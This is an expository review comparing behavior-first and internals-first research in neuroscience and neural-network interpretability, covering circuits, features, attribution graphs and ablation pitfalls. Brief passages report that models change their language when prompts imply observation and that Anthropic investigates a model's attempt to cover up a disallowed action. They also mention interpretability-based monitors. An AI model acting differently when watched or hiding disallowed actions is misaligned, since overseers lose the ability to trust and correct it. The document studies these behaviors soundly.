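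Researchers looked for these delay lines and coincidence detectors in barn owls and largely found them. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recording and anatomy alone would have led to such a rich explanation, because researchers knew from Jeffress's theory what to look for.

Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit. A leading account is that they compare how strongly two large groups of neurons respond, one on each side of the brain, instead of reading the direction from a row of finely tuned cells. A lesion study in either animal could show that a region is necessary for localizing sound, but that finding would not show that the two brains work differently.

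The example makes a good case for having a theory before looking at neurons. It gives weaker support to the idea that researchers can work out most of the explanation from behavior, because owls and gerbils both locate the sound, and researchers had to study their circuits to learn that they do so differently. Krakauer told Rutt something similar, that researchers get candidate algorithms by analyzing behavior and use neural data to choose between them.

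### Slowness in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, a symptom known as *bradykinesia*. The cause is a loss of dopamine in a brain region called the substantia nigra, and medication that raises dopamine temporarily restores some of their speed. This causal account is strong, but it doesn't explain why a shortage of dopamine should make people slow.

In a 2007 study of reaching, Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer compared two explanations for why patients move slowly. Patients may have lost some control over their movements and slow down to stay accurate, as anyone does when threading a needle. Or they may be able to move faster without unusual errors, but their brains treat the effort as less worthwhile. Patients who have to move fast should lose more accuracy than healthy people do if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

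The results favored the second answer. Krakauer told Rutt that patients move slowly because they "want to move more slowly", although this preference is implicit, not a conscious choice. Everyone who reaches for a glass of water weighs the effort of moving fast against the benefit of getting there sooner. If effort counts for more, people prefer to move more slowly, even when their control of movement is intact.

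Neuroscientists could now look for something more specific than "the cause of slowness". In later experiments on mice, researchers found cells in the dorsal striatum whose activity rises and falls with the vigor of movement. When they suppressed these cells with light, the mice moved less vigorously. The intervention was standard, but interpreting the result depended on the human study.

Krakauer and colleagues give two more examples. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field and change its frequency when a neighbor's field interferes. Researchers had learned much about the circuit by distorting the field across the whole fish, but they discovered how the hindbrain filters signals from prey only after careful tracking of hunting fish led them to use small, local distortions. The second example is how people adapt their reaching to a disturbance. This had seemed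 to be a single learning process in the cerebellum, but behavioral experiments showed that it combines several processes, in proportions that vary with instructions and feedback.

All four examples involve neural interventions or recordings at some stage, and Krakauer and colleagues do not want to give these up. They call for a pluralistic neuroscience in which behavioral work provides understanding and interventions test causality. They write that behavioral research comes first "for the most part". Krakauer told Rutt that he does not want to curtail work at any level, and that he thinks of the worm's complete wiring diagram as a library where researchers with a hypothesis can look things up. He doubts that they will find explanations by staring at the diagram without one.

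### Froemke's reply

The neuroscientist Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, agrees that the four examples are major successes and that they owe their success to theory. But most behaviors have no such theory, and the advice to begin with a formal analysis of behavior is hard to follow when nobody knows how to write one. For example, nobody has a counterpart to Jeffress's model for social bonding. Researchers have studied social bonding in voles for decades, but Froemke calls it ill-defined even in humans.

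Froemke also questions the word "natural". Krakauer and colleagues tie behavior to what an animal does to survive in its native habitat. That works for an owl, but humans and mice are generalists that adapt to wherever they live. Froemke doubts that humans have a native habitat at all, and asks whether sending a robot to Mars is natural behavior. He suggests that the native habitat of common laboratory mice is now the institutional animal facility. Schoolchildren and medical students regularly do something similar to memorizing lists of words, a laboratory task that may seem artificial.

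Natural behavior could also mean whatever an animal does most often in a given setting. Froemke points out that this definition would exclude rare but very important events, such as childbirth. It would also help little with psychiatric disorders, because people with and without a disorder spend most of their time doing the same things, such as eating or sleeping.

Artificial experiments have taught researchers a lot. Froemke's favorite is a 1998 study by Hofman and colleagues, who fitted four adults with molds that changed the shape of their outer ears in a way that doesn't happen in nature. The volunteers wore them almost continuously for six weeks, with no training. At first they could hardly tell how high or low a sound came from, though they could still tell left from right. Their accuracy recovered over several weeks. When the molds came out, the volunteers could immediately localize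 sounds normally, so the brain must have kept the old mapping from sound to location while it learned the new one.

The ear-mold study is a strong argument against insisting on natural tasks, but it doesn't weaken the case for studying behavior carefully. Hofman and colleagues learned from behavior alone that the brain stores several mappings and that judging a sound's elevation depends on the shape of the ear. The Parkinson's study was a laboratory experiment too. Krakauer and colleagues in effect recommend both decomposing behavior and preferring natural behavior, and it is possible to accept the first recommendation without the second.

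Froemke also considers a theoretical framework essential, but he disagrees about the order. He suspects that researchers can build one only after they have tested animals at their limits, under highly artificial conditions. He prefers to judge which behaviors matter by objective outcomes, above all survival and reproduction. One group filmed 81 killifish from adolescence until death and found that fish with longer periods of inactivity early on tended to die sooner. Froemke says studies like this are largely correlational, because it is hard to trace a death to any single choice the animal made.

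Others defend studying animals in the wild. The Transmitter's *Wild and free* describes recordings of seals asleep in the ocean. During REM sleep, the seals turned belly up and slowly spiraled downward for hundreds of meters. No one could have seen this in a pool. The Transmitter's *Natural neuroscience*, an excerpt from a book by Nachum Ulanovsky, gives the example of *place cells*, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. John O'Keefe made his early recordings of them in rats that explored freely, when most neuroscientists thought more experimental control was always better.

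The contrast between tasks and natural behavior may also be less sharp than either side assumes. Weinreb, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spontaneous behavior is a succession of self-directed tasks* that animals left to themselves also pursue a series of goals. If so, the main difference in an experimental task is that the experimenter chooses the goal instead of the animal.

### Factual recall at four levels

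Several groups have recommended the behavior-first approach to people who study artificial networks. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies only locate the components that causally affect the output. They propose a framework, based on a four-level version of Marr's scheme, in which researchers explain the problem, the algorithm, the basic operations, and the parts of the network that carry them out.

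Their running example is factual recall, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, here (France, capital, Paris). The problem is to fill in a triple's missing attribute so that the completed triple belongs to a given domain of facts, such as political geography. Defining the problem this way requires the researcher to specify which facts and which prompts count.

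For the algorithm, they propose that the model boosts every attribute associated with the subject, every attribute associated with the relation, and every attribute associated with the two together. It then combines the boosts and picks the highest. With made-up numbers and simple addition, this could look as follows:

| Possible answer | Boost from "France" | Boost from "capital" | Boost from both together | Total |
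|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| French | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A rival algorithm might look up the stored answer for "capital of France", using only the boost that "capital" and "France" give together. The two algorithms agree on every ordinary question about capitals, but a researcher could tell them apart by asking for the capital of an invented country. If the model uses the first algorithm, it should still lean toward names of real capitals, because the word "capital" boosts them all. The rival algorithm gives no particular reason to expect this. The researcher can run this test before measuring or changing any activations.

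The next level describes the basic operations. Vilas and colleagues suggest a *key-value memory*, in which a key detects a pattern in the input (such as "France") and the matching value supplies associated information. MLP blocks can implement such a memory, so the researcher can predict that some vectors in the first weight matrix of an MLP block will respond strongly to the subject, and that the corresponding vectors in the second matrix will promote its attributes. The researcher doesn't need to look inside the model until this point.

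Researchers usually work in a different order. They start with a set of prompts, apply patching, and then label what they find. Vilas and colleagues describe what can go wrong. Earlier work had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model. A later study found that this did not imply, as had seemed natural, that editing those layers was the best way to change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had misjudged what the layers do because nobody had spelled out the steps of recall.

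They also distinguish a behavior from the *capacity*, or underlying ability, that it reflects. An image model that labels both cats and dogs as animals may have an abstract concept of animals, or it may rely on the backgrounds in the photographs. A language model may fail to name a capital because it never learned the fact or because the wording of the question kept it from recalling the fact. A good account of recall should distinguish these two causes and cover the varied ways real users ask questions.

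### Ethology and psychophysics for networks

He and colleagues also use Marr's levels, and they borrow from two traditions for studying behavior. One is *ethology*, the study of what animals do naturally. Its counterpart for networks would be a large-scale analysis of what deployed models do with the inputs they receive. Researchers might identify which kinds of false statement users encounter most often, then look for the mechanism behind them. At present, researchers mostly pick a behavior because it interests them or is easy to score.

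*Psychophysics*, by contrast, uses tightly controlled and often unnatural stimuli to isolate one ability. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, made pictures of objects with the wrong texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Image-recognition networks relied more on texture than on shape to classify them. Accuracy on normal photographs could not have shown this, because shape and texture go together in those images.

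The same approach works on IOI. Two algorithms, removing repeated names and picking the least frequent name, fit the original prompts equally well. Neither gives an answer when an added sentence makes each name occur twice, yet GPT-2 small still usually gave the right name a higher probability on such prompts. It must therefore use something else as well, perhaps the fact that "John" comes just before "gave". A psychophysicist would then vary the counts and the position of the names separately, for instance with a prompt mentioning Mary twice and John three times. The results would narrow down the possible algorithms before anyone ablated an attention head.

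He and his colleagues also apply their approach to deception. They would first define what a model has to do for its output to count as deceptive, then measure how often this happens as they vary the prompts, the training data and the architecture. They would look for representations and circuits only after that. A researcher who skipped the first steps might collect false statements and find components active during all of them, even though some of the statements were honest mistakes and others were lines in a story.

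Proponents of starting from behavior acknowledge that categories such as "memory" or "deception" come from everyday psychology and may not correspond to anything in the system. For this reason, some neuroscientists would rather begin with the hardware.

### Prompting as an experiment

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) go further and call prompting a behavioral science. They distinguish *prompt science* from *prompt engineering*, the search for whatever wording gives the best result. In prompt science, researchers vary prompts in a structured way to test a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's accuracy on math problems.

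One of their examples is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, HELLO becomes KHOOR. The procedure is the same for every shift, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on all of them. But the language models that researchers tested in 2023 and 2024 did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse on others. They were also better at decoding messages than at encoding them.

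A researcher who looked for a circuit using only a shift of 13 could easily have reported finding "the shift cipher circuit". A few prompts with other shifts would have shown that the label was too broad. Newer models may handle every shift, but a researcher would still have to check this before naming the circuit.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the source of the cipher results, argues that researchers should start from the problem language models learned to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. That would explain the pattern fairly well. Text with a shift of 13 is much more common online than text with a shift of 12. Decoding also produces ordinary English, which is easier for a model trained on text to predict than the strings that encoding produces, such as TQXXA.

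Models are convenient subjects for such experiments. Holtzman and Tan note that researchers can make them nearly deterministic, retest the same model with a slightly different question, and run many experiments in parallel. People can't be retested this way because they remember the first question.

Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting revealed nearly every major capability researchers have found in language models, while interpretability has mostly confirmed what people already suspected. Even if they are right, finding a capability doesn't explain how it works. Small transformers trained to add numbers on a clock face (where 9 + 5 = 2) can learn different algorithms that all give correct answers. As with the owl and the gerbil, it is hard to tell these algorithms apart from their answers alone. Holtzman and Tan accept this division of labor, expecting prompting to find regularities and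 anomalies and mechanistic work to make them precise.

### Natural behavior in a system trained on text

If an unnatural laboratory task can mislead researchers about an animal, an unnatural prompt might mislead them about a network. But He and colleagues admit that natural behavior is hard to define for a network, which has to learn most of what it can do.

Text prediction is one candidate for a language model's natural behavior. Krakauer and colleagues regard behavior as a product of evolution, and the nearest thing to evolution in a language model is its training. By this standard, completing a sentence about Mary and John is fairly natural, but encoding a message by shifting each letter 12 places is not. However, developers usually train chat models further, on conversations and on tasks with a reward, so predicting internet text is only part of their history. In addition, according to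 He and colleagues, the abilities of large models go well beyond the explicit training task. Similarly, saying that brains evolved to produce offspring is too general to explain how an owl finds a mouse.

Natural behavior could also be defined as whatever a model does in everyday use. Froemke's remark about laboratory mice applies here, since a chat model also operates in an environment that people built for it. This definition has a practical advantage, since companies can sample real conversations, but it would mean that natural behavior changes whenever users find a new use for the model.

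A third possibility is what a model does when nobody asks it for anything. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) put language models in a continuous loop with a memory and no task. Each agent settled into one of three patterns: carrying out projects, investigating its own workings, or writing philosophy. But a model does nothing until someone runs it, and the researchers designed the loop and the memory, so the setup is more like an empty cage than the wild.

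The system around a model affects which behaviors researchers can observe. A basic language model's behavior is just its output, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but an agent can do more. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) argues that many agent behaviors rarely come from the model alone and appear only when developers add components such as memory and tools. A circuit that researchers find in the bare model may therefore explain only part of what the agent does.

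None of these definitions is clearly the right one, and researchers may not need to choose. They could say which set of inputs they want to explain and why it matters, then check whether their prompts are typical of that set. The 15 IOI templates were not sampled from any particular set of inputs, so a circuit that works on them may not work on ordinary stories with two names.

Realistic tests may matter more for language models than for mice. Froemke remarks that animals presumably do not know they are in an experiment. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models' language varied systematically with what the prompt implied about who was observing them, contrary to Holtzman and Tan's statement that language models have no observer effects. The study therefore recommends evaluations that look like ordinary use. In circuit research, an obvious test prompt could bring out a different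 behavior, and perhaps a different circuit, than the same request from a user would.

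## The view that research should start from the internals

Some neuroscientists prefer to describe and disturb a brain's parts first and only then ask what abilities those parts support. They fear that starting from a mistaken theory of behavior would mislead them in their later work. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped start mechanistic interpretability, has made a similar case for neural networks. Vilas and colleagues quote him on studying models "without a priori theories". Researchers who take this approach break a network into its smallest parts, work out what each one does, and combine these findings until they can explain the model's behavior.

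One argument for starting from the internals is that nobody designed a neural network's mechanisms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the weights, and there is no particular reason for the resulting parts to match a list of tasks that a person would write.

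In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, a file of machine instructions without the readable source code. The network's weights correspond to the file, and its architecture to the machine that runs it. An engineer can learn a lot from such a file without knowing whether it is a game or a spreadsheet. The analogy also suggests that network researchers, who have the weights, are better placed than Jonas and Kording, who lesioned a chip that did not contain the code of the games it ran.

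Researchers who choose their tasks beforehand will also miss any mechanism they didn't think to look for. This matters for safety because the most harmful behavior may be one that nobody has tested. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), quoted at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that people keep discovering previously unknown capabilities in large models years after training.

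### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages of studying neural networks instead of brains. Jonas and Kording had several of these advantages with their simulated chip, so access alone doesn't guarantee understanding. But each advantage removes some obstacle that neuroscientists face.

The first is complete recording. A neuroscientist can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and the recordings are noisy. A network researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and return to the same neurons a year later. This removes missing data and measurement error, but coincidences remain, and there are more of them when there are more neurons to search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers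 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks. If a researcher tests each one for a link with some irrelevant property at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 1,800 should pass by chance. According to Méloux and colleagues, several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

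The second advantage Olah lists is that researchers have a neural network's weights as well as its wiring. A complete map of a brain's connections, a *connectome*, would still not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. With a neural network, researchers don't have to guess from recordings which parts can influence which, as Jonas and Kording did when they used Granger causality. They still have to find out what the parts at either end of a connection represent.

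The third advantage applies mainly to image networks, which reuse the same detector at every position in the picture. Human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000 distinct ones. Researchers can therefore study every neuron in those layers instead of a possibly unrepresentative sample. Transformers also reuse their weights at each token, but the large ones still have millions of neurons.

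The fourth is a technique called *feature visualization*. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect the whole head, an ear, the way fur parts, or something in the background that often accompanies dogs. Olah observes that researchers can't just test a few hypotheses, because they don't know everything a neuron might detect. Instead, they start with an image of random noise and adjust it step by step to make the neuron fire more. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron detects heads, and if only an eye emerges, it probably detects eyes.

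This avoids the mistake made with the brightness-tuned transistors, whose activity was related to brightness only by accident. But the picture depends partly on the constraints that researchers add to keep it from looking like static, and the method is harder to use on text, because a word can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel can. The method also shows only what activates a neuron, not what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

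The fifth advantage is control. Optogenetics only switches neurons on or off temporarily, but network researchers can set any neuron to any value and edit single weights. Olah mentions one study in which researchers removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and another in which they blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Even weight edits are reversible, because researchers can restore the original weights, and the network doesn't relearn anything between experiments, as an injured animal might. But this control doesn't make a drop in performance any easier to interpret, and other components can still compensate within the same run.

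In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a large piece of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the model. This is a much more demanding test than ablation, because a researcher can remove a part without knowing how it works, but a replacement built on a wrong explanation should fail.

Finally, everyone can study the same network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and colleagues can't examine that same neuron in another animal. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 in the standard InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone who doubts it can check. If a replication fails, differences between individuals can't be the reason. However, all these studies examine a single individual, and another network might work differently.

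### Stable algorithms, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues took up this last problem in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and followed the circuits for four simple tasks, including IOI, across 300 billion tokens of training. The models had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

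Models of different sizes acquired these abilities, and the types of attention head behind them, after training on roughly the same number of tokens. Individual heads changed function during training, but the overall algorithm stayed largely the same. For example, a head that copied names at one stage could later stop doing so while another took over.

This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn general lessons from one network, but it suggests that those lessons concern the algorithm. A claim such as "this head moves names" could become false before the same model finished training, so a catalog of parts would need constant revision. The result also comes from small models and from tasks the researchers picked in advance. Later work found that GPT-2's circuit for IOI varies with the order of the names, so the result doesn't show that an algorithm is equally stable across inputs.

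### Learned features and the capital of Texas

Researchers who start from a network's parts must first decide what the parts are. Neurons looked like a poor choice, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns across many neurons.

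Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Training rewards the second network for reproducing the activations accurately and penalizes it for using many features at once. Researchers don't give it a task or a list of concepts, and they name the features afterward by looking at the texts that activate each one. In principle, this could reveal concepts that no researcher would have thought to test for.

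In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. For a single prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. To build it, they replaced the model's MLP blocks with the features, held the attention weights at their values from the original run, and added a correction for what the features failed to reproduce. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 2 contributes 0.8 to a later one if the connection between them has a weight of 0.4. The researchers discarded the small contributions and grouped similar features by hand.

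One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, although the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. The word "capital" activated features that promote names of capitals, and these combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used both methods at once.

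Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features represent the state in a form that later steps use, because changing features that merely accompanied the answer should not have produced the correct capital of another state.

Still, the researchers chose the prompt to find out whether the model reasons in two steps, even though the Texas features came out of training without a task. The graph explains one word of output on one sentence, and the model might process a question about Dallas differently halfway through a long conversation.

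Another case from the same study makes a better argument for looking inside. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" active before it began the second line, which it ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed these features, it ended the line with "habit". They had expected the model to write word by word and find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Examining the internals corrected this hypothesis, even though the researchers had again picked the prompt. By their own estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases show the method at its best.

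### Assumptions about parts

Vilas and colleagues reply that no method is free of theory. A researcher who claims to use no theory must still decide which part to study and at what level of detail, what to perturb, and which behavior to count as the response. In the Dallas case, the researchers chose to study learned features, swap one state for another, and count the next word as the response. They also had to judge from examples what each feature meant. Automated methods also depend on theory, because someone has to build these choices into them.

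A 2026 dispute shows how much can depend on which parts of a network researchers treat as its units. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary neurons were the right units all along. He had worked with Olah on the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination.

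In his view, much of what looks like arbitrary mixing in a neuron is the result of growth in small steps. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could easily think the two jobs were unrelated. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of the units they examined had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

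The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the newer models and tools differ from those of 2023. Cammarata also stresses that his figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on whether weak activations count. He calls the argument a working hypothesis. Whether or not he is right, the conclusions rest on a theory of what the parts are. If he is right, many researchers who wanted to avoid theory spent years building tools around a mistaken one. Otherwise, reading neurons directly will mislead people as the field originally feared.

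The two approaches still differ, because assuming that concepts are sparse is much less specific than assuming that the model has an IOI circuit, and it leaves more room for surprises like the planned rhyme. Vilas and colleagues mainly object to leaving assumptions unstated, because researchers can test only those they have stated. They also doubt that success with small problems in small networks will carry over to the complex abilities people most want to understand.

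### The precedent of brain wiring maps

Neuroscientists have already tried this approach on a large scale. Supporters of projects such as the Human Connectome Project expected a sufficiently detailed map of the brain's connections to reveal how the brain produces cognitive abilities. Vilas and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Gomez-Marin's verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered", and give two reasons. Circuits rarely correspond one to one with the steps of a cognitive process, and the map is too large to search exhaustively, so researchers need prior ideas about where to look.

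The Human Connectome Project is a weaker precedent than it first appears because it relied on brain scans, which show bundles of fibers and not individual connections. Neural network researchers have every connection and its exact strength. The worm *C. elegans* is a closer comparison. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, and almost four decades later Haspel and colleagues were still proposing ways to find out what those neurons compute. Network researchers can already run the experiments that Haspel and colleagues proposed, but both of Vilas and colleagues' reasons still apply, since better measurements don't make parts correspond to abilities or identify where to look among millions of features.

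### Anthropic's change of priorities

In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. A complete account has proven difficult. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

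Lindsey gives another reason besides difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

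The *Jacobian lens*, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, is an example of the newer work. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts and uses the average to read out which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Some positions add mostly noise, so the improved version sorts activations into clusters and largely ignores the noisy ones. A researcher can use the lens without knowing the circuit that produced a concept.

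Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote it, described a case study in which nearly complete reverse engineering would not have helped, but comparing the activations on two prompts did.

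These decisions don't show that a complete account is impossible, because both teams based them partly on what would be useful soon. But they do mean that much of the work now starts with something a model did, and researchers then examine its internals to find out why. Lindsey reports, for example, that the team now puts considerable effort into investigating incidents such as a model's attempt to cover up a disallowed action.

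## What removing a component shows

Whether researchers start with a system's behavior or its internals, they usually end up removing a part to see what fails. Jonas and Kording's chip lesions and Krakauer and colleagues' critique both give reasons to be careful in interpreting the failure. The precise control that Olah values in networks removes some of the problems neuroscientists have had with lesions. Other problems arise because a system's parts depend on each other, and these would remain even with perfectly precise damage.

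### A song that survives the lesion

Neuroscientists often investigate what a brain area does by silencing it briefly and seeing which behavior suffers. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) tried this method on two learned skills that survive permanent damage to the silenced areas.

The first skill was pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which rats had learned to do for water. In earlier work, the same laboratory had destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats and found the skill intact 5 to 10 days later. This time the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, into the motor cortex of five rats. Performance dropped sharply, even though the drug reached a much smaller volume than the lesions had. One rat went through both procedures. It performed badly under the drug but as well as ever ten days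 after a permanent lesion.

The other skill was the courtship song of zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to a second area, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds did not sing for two days, so they could not have relearned the song by practicing, yet when they started again their songs were much as before. Another five birds, which received muscimol in Nif, typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC cannot explain the result.

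The researchers recorded from HVC on one side of the brain while destroying Nif on the same side with an electric current. They analyzed only the four birds, out of eleven, in which they had destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif. Activity in HVC fell at once, and some of the first songs, about an hour later, were badly degraded. By the second day, the song had reliably recovered. By the third day, HVC's activity during singing differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in such recordings.

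The likely explanation is that HVC neurons need a certain amount of excitation to fire, and Nif normally supplies some of it. Without that input they don't get enough, until they gradually become more excitable. Otchy and colleagues simulated this with a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next. Without Nif's input, the chain ran slowly and often stopped early, as the birds' songs did. Other mechanisms could also explain this.

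Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* for a behavior if the behavior needs the area's activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* area contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif seems to be permissive for the adult song. A researcher who had used only the drug would probably have concluded that Nif helps generate the song, and one who had made only permanent lesions would have missed that Nif can affect it. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised by the difference and said that any manipulation may show only part of the picture.

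### Ablation without recovery

Network researchers are worse off than Otchy and colleagues in one respect. Ablating a component is like silencing a brain area with a drug, and there is no equivalent of recovery after a lesion. Later layers receive the altered input within the same run, and because the weights are fixed, they are no better adjusted to it on the thousandth run than on the first. Researchers could retrain the network without the component, but training might build a new mechanism instead of revealing what the old one depended on.

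Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe the problem as taking the model *off-distribution*. An ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce. Because such combinations don't occur in training, the later layers may respond erratically, and the score may drop more because of that response than because the component's computation is missing.

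Their best example involves a step that researchers often ignore. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. This step is called *LayerNorm*. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later component changes its output, the effect on the correct token's logit is:

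change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The *direct effect* is the amount that the head itself adds to that logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. If the ablation reduces the direct effect to zero, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so the head looks less than half as important as its direct effect indicates, even though no other component has compensated for its removal.

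The type of ablation matters here. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on about 91 percent of these tokens with resampling ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation, and all of them with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding S at its original value.

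Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the three kinds of ablation on one scale. They asked four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge statements as true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. The *dose* λ describes how far an intervention moves a neuron from its activation on the actual statement (λ = 1) toward its activation on the partner statement (λ = −1). The formula is λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m is the midpoint between the two activations, Δ is the partner's activation minus the original, and v is the value the researcher inserts.

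Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m is 2. For the true statement, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 2/(−2) = −2. The researcher meant to delete the signal but has pushed it well past the value that goes with "false". For the false statement, Δ is +2 and the dose is +2, so the same ablation strengthens the signal for the correct answer. Mean ablation does better on this pair, because if the average is 2, the dose is 0. But even with the method fixed, the dose depends on the data. For a true statement with an activation of 2.4 whose partner has 2.2, inserting 2 gives a dose of −3.

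Faithfulness scores have the same weakness, since calculating one means ablating everything outside the circuit, which for Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes 118 heads. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the scores depend on how researchers do this ablation. In a made-up example, a circuit leaves out a head that writes the same constant on every prompt, and later layers depend on that constant, which makes the head a rough counterpart of Nif. The full network scores 4 and the empty circuit 0. Mean ablation keeps the constant in place, so the circuit scores 3.6 and its faithfulness is 0.90. Zero ablation removes the constant, so the circuit scores 1.2 and its faithfulness is 0.30. The circuit contains nearly all the information that varies with the prompt, as the higher faithfulness score suggests, but the lower one reflects its lack of a constant that the network needs.

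### Two parts that can each do the job

Removing a part can also make it look less important than it is, as in Wang and colleagues' hypothetical example of two parallel circuits. Suppose each circuit is a single component, A or B, and the network scores 4 if at least one works and 0 if neither does.

| Removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| A and B | 0 |

A researcher who tests components one at a time will discard both. A method that keeps earlier removals in place as it tests the rest, as ACDC does with edges, will do somewhat better. It removes whichever component it tests first, keeps the other, and produces a circuit with a faithfulness of 1. But the order of testing determines whether that circuit contains A or B, and the result doesn't show that a second circuit exists.

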